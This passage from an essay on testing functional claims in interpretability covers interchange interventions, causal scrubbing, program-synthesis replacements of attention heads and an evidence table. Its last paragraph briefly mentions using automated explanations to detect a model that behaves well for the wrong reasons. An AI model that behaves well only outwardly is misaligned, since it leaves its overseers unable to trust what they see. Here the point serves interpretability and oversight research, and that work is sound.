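$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network}_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = \text{algorithm}_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the base input, $x'$ is the source input, and $N$ is the number of pairs. $L \leftarrow x'$ means that the component $L$ takes the activation it had on $x'$, and $S \leftarrow x'$ means the same for the matching variable in the algorithm. The bracket is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same answer and 0 if they don't. If every source is the same as its base, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the two give the same answer.

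A false claim can still score above zero. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are digits from 0 to 9 and the experimenter picks the inputs at random. A component that carries only $a$ matches the predictions for $a + b$ whenever the two inputs have the same $b$, which is 10% of the time. A component that the network ignores matches whenever both inputs have the same $a + b$, which is 6.7% of the time.

These scores are low because the sum can take many values. Coincidences are much more common on true-or-false tasks. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compare the symbols in three pairs. The right answer was "true" if the symbols differed in both of the first two pairs or matched in the third. Each of these three conditions held half the time, and the model was right 99.7% of the time.

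The claim that one location in the middle of the model "carries the final answer" scored about 78%. Li and colleagues then sorted the inputs into groups within which the swaps nearly always worked. In the main group, the first two pairs never both differed, so the answer depended only on the third pair. On these inputs, a component that tracks the third pair looks exactly like one that carries the final answer.

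Such a component would score about 81%. The claim fails only if the third pair doesn't match in the source input and the two inputs disagree about whether the first two pairs both differ. The first happens half the time and the second 3/8 of the time, so the claim fails about 19% of the time. A claim that leaves out two of the three conditions can therefore reach about the score that Li and colleagues observed.

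Li and colleagues also used the groups to improve the claim. They added a variable for "the first two pairs both differ", found a place in the model that matched it almost perfectly, and repeated the process until they had recovered the whole structure. They knew the formula in advance, which made the groups easier to interpret than they would be in an ordinary language model.

A low score counts against an algorithm only for the alignments tested, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong ones can miss a structure that is there. A high score doesn't rule out an incompatible algorithm that scores just as well. It also means little if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated, since any algorithm for a task can then match any network that performs it.

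The method has also worked on a less artificial task. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not". A logical algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase supplied the right answers. A version of BERT got 88% right, and its activations partly matched the algorithm's variables. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such match. The comparison is useful because the method could have found a match in both networks or in neither.

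### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether a swap changes the answer in the predicted way. *Causal scrubbing* makes all the swaps that should *not* matter if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether the network still performs well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

In the network that adds three numbers, suppose we hypothesize that one component carries $a + b$, another carries $c$, and nothing else matters. On the input (1, 2, 3), the experimenter gives the first component its activation from a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (2, 1, 6). The second component gets its activation from another input in which $c$ is 3. Everything else gets activations from unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If the first component carries only $a$,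 the output will usually be wrong, because the other activations come from inputs chosen without regard to $b$.

Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads in this way, using a two-layer model and text on which induction is often useful. A simple version of the account, in which the head matches a single token, recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A version that let the head match three tokens in a row and receive information by a few more routes recovered 86%. The first result shows that the simple mechanism leaves out most of what makes the head useful on real text, though it doesn't rule out that the mechanism is present.

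The percentage scores are hard to compare because a vaguer hypothesis permits fewer swaps. In a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research started from a basic hypothesis and added details about how the heads get their information. Adding one detail gave a score of 88%, adding a different one instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters permits no swaps, so it would score 100%.

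Scrubbing also can't separate two quantities that always vary together in the data. If $a$ and $b$ were equal in every example, the hypotheses "carries $a + b$" and "carries $2a$" would permit the same swaps. The score can also be too high if a hypothesis leaves out a component that counteracts the behaviour, such as head 10.7 in the name task.

A few months after publication, a member of the team commented on the article that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores. They proposed using the scores to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that the model will get wrong. This is a good test of a functional claim in any case, because it requires predictions about inputs that played no part in developing the claim.

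### Hand-written replacements

If researchers know what a component does, they should be able to build a substitute for it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes an early attempt with InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves. The researchers worked out from the weights how these neurons detect a curve, then built an artificial version by setting the weights of a new network by hand. The artificial neurons responded much like the originals to synthetic curves of many sizes and angles, though they performed less well with colours and textures. This is strong evidence that the researchers' account includes the main steps, since they could not have built a working detector from the label "curve centre" alone.

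Hayes, Li and Andreas went further in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) and put the substitutes into working language models. They had another language model write a short Python program for each of 1,664 attention heads. Each program reads the text and predicts how the head will divide its attention. To score a program, they added up the smaller of the real and predicted shares at each position, then divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head divides its attention 70% to 30% and the program predicts 50% to 50%, the score is (0.5 + 0.3)/(0.7 + 0.5), or 67%. The best available programs averaged 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in a newer Llama model.

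When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of a model's heads with programs, starting with the best matches, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. That result needs to be compared with two controls, using the wrong programs and deleting the heads. The wrong programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads. But in TinyLlama, the matched programs did no better than deletion until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. On benchmark questions, deleting heads from GPT-2 was about as harmless as replacing them until around half were gone. Many of the best-matched heads therefore seem to do little on these tests, so good performance after replacing them is weak evidence that the programs are right.

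The programs also specify only which positions each head attends to, but the original weights still determine what the head adds to the residual stream.

Even a perfect replacement wouldn't prove that the original works the same way. A table of all sums up to 9 + 9 could replace an adder on single digits, although it doesn't add. To tell them apart, an experimenter could extend the range of inputs or intervene on the steps between input and output.

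### The requirements applied to the cases

In the following table, "yes" means researchers have specified the item and have good evidence for it, "partly" means the specification or the evidence is incomplete, and "no" means the item is still open.

| Component | Boundary | Inputs and outputs | Mapping | Range | Capacity | Use by later parts | Rivals and nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder in the 6502 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
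| Induction head | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Copy suppression head | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge neurons | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Language units | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Domain neurons | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Repeated layers 45 to 51 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

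The claim about the adder meets every requirement because engineers designed the circuit, and their diagram rules out rival mechanisms. Both kinds of attention head have a stated mapping, but tests on real text showed that these mappings are incomplete. The claim about induction heads also faces a rival mechanism, the position-based one in GPT-2.

Knowledge neurons affect a model's answers about facts, but nobody has specified which inputs should activate a given neuron and by how much. The key-value formula gives a mapping for the whole MLP block but doesn't explain why these few neurons are associated with Dublin. It also remains a serious possibility that the neurons encode word patterns rather than facts.

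Researchers chose language units, domain neurons and repeated layers by a threshold or a search, then measured the effect on a broad ability. They did not establish what these components read or write.

A low row is not a verdict on a study, since many of these studies set out to test selectivity and did so well.

### Rewriting "reasoning cortex"

Ng's "reasoning cortex" is a useful example to rewrite because it leaves so many of these items open. A functional claim about the best block of repeated layers might look like this:

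In this version of Qwen2-72B, layers 45 to 51 read a pair of two-digit numbers and a rough estimate of their product, and write a more accurate estimate. Later layers turn this estimate into the digits of the answer, which lets the model multiply without writing out its working.

Nobody has shown that any of this is true. To support it, researchers would first have to find out several things:

- *Whether the boundary is real.* On new multiplication problems, moving either edge of the block by one layer should reduce the benefit of repeating it.
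- *Whether the estimate exists.* A probe should find a rough product in the stream before layer 45 and a more accurate one after layer 51. The same probe should do worse on a network with random weights.
- *Whether the block calculates.* The experimenter could run the model on 78 × 46, which is 3,588, but insert the estimate from 62 × 31, which is 1,922, just before layer 45. If the block uses the original numbers to correct the estimate, the answer should move back towards 3,588. If it only passes the estimate on, the answer should stay near 1,922.
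- *Whether later layers use the result.* Inserting a different estimate after layer 51 should change the answer to match.
- *Whether a rival explains the benefit.* Researchers would also have to rule out gradual refinement and tidier formatting.

The rewritten claim covers much less than "reasoning", but a single experiment could prove it wrong. It leaves out the emotion ratings that Ng also used to choose the block, which would need either a second claim or a more general one that explains both results.

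### Distributed and multi-purpose components

One objection is that these requirements suit microprocessors better than neural networks. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept often involves many neurons. If a functional claim must name one component with one job, such claims might never cover most of what a network does.

But a component doesn't have to be a neuron. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example in which two neurons represent two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in a mixed form:

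$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

Each neuron represents a mix of both bits, but $0.94\,y_1 - 0.34\,y_2$ equals $x_1$, apart from rounding. An experimenter can swap this combination between two inputs and leave $x_2$ unchanged, so the direction it defines meets the requirements.

A component with several jobs can have several functional claims, each with its own range and capacity. Sometimes one broader claim can replace them, as copy suppression did for head 10.7. The claims don't have to be exact. Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and suggest that the standard should depend on the use, requiring near-perfect accuracy only for inputs where a mistake would be dangerous.

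The objection is stronger when no simple combination of neurons works. More complicated combinations again risk a meaningless match, so researchers would have to test them on new kinds of input. If no boundary holds up, the network may have the capacity but no separate component for it.

### Components with no short description

A second objection is that some components may have no description shorter than their weights. Redwood Research warned in 2022 that much of what powerful AI systems do might be "irreducibly complex". Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote in a comment on the article that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that he wished the team had never worked on the problem. He recommends judging research on model internals by whether it improves performance on practical tasks.

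Many components may well be like this. Even so, a component can have a function that is short to describe when its contents are not. A phone book contains thousands of unrelated entries, but knowing that it "takes a name and returns a number" lets us predict what will happen if we change one of them. The lookup tables in DeepSeek's Engram hold billions of learned numbers, but a short formula describes how the module reads them and uses the result. A short description may also cover only some of a component's inputs. One component in Li and colleagues' model followed a simple rule for most inputs but not for the rest.

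Without a short description of any kind, researchers can still make response, necessity and selectivity claims. These are often enough for practical purposes such as deciding which part of a model to edit or monitor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that practical tests also need null networks, because a method can seem useful on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it.

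An explanation might be useful even if it is too long for anyone to understand. Redwood Research suggested that computers could search for such explanations and check them automatically, for example to detect whether a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. These explanations would still have to specify what each component reads and writes, or a computer would have nothing to check.
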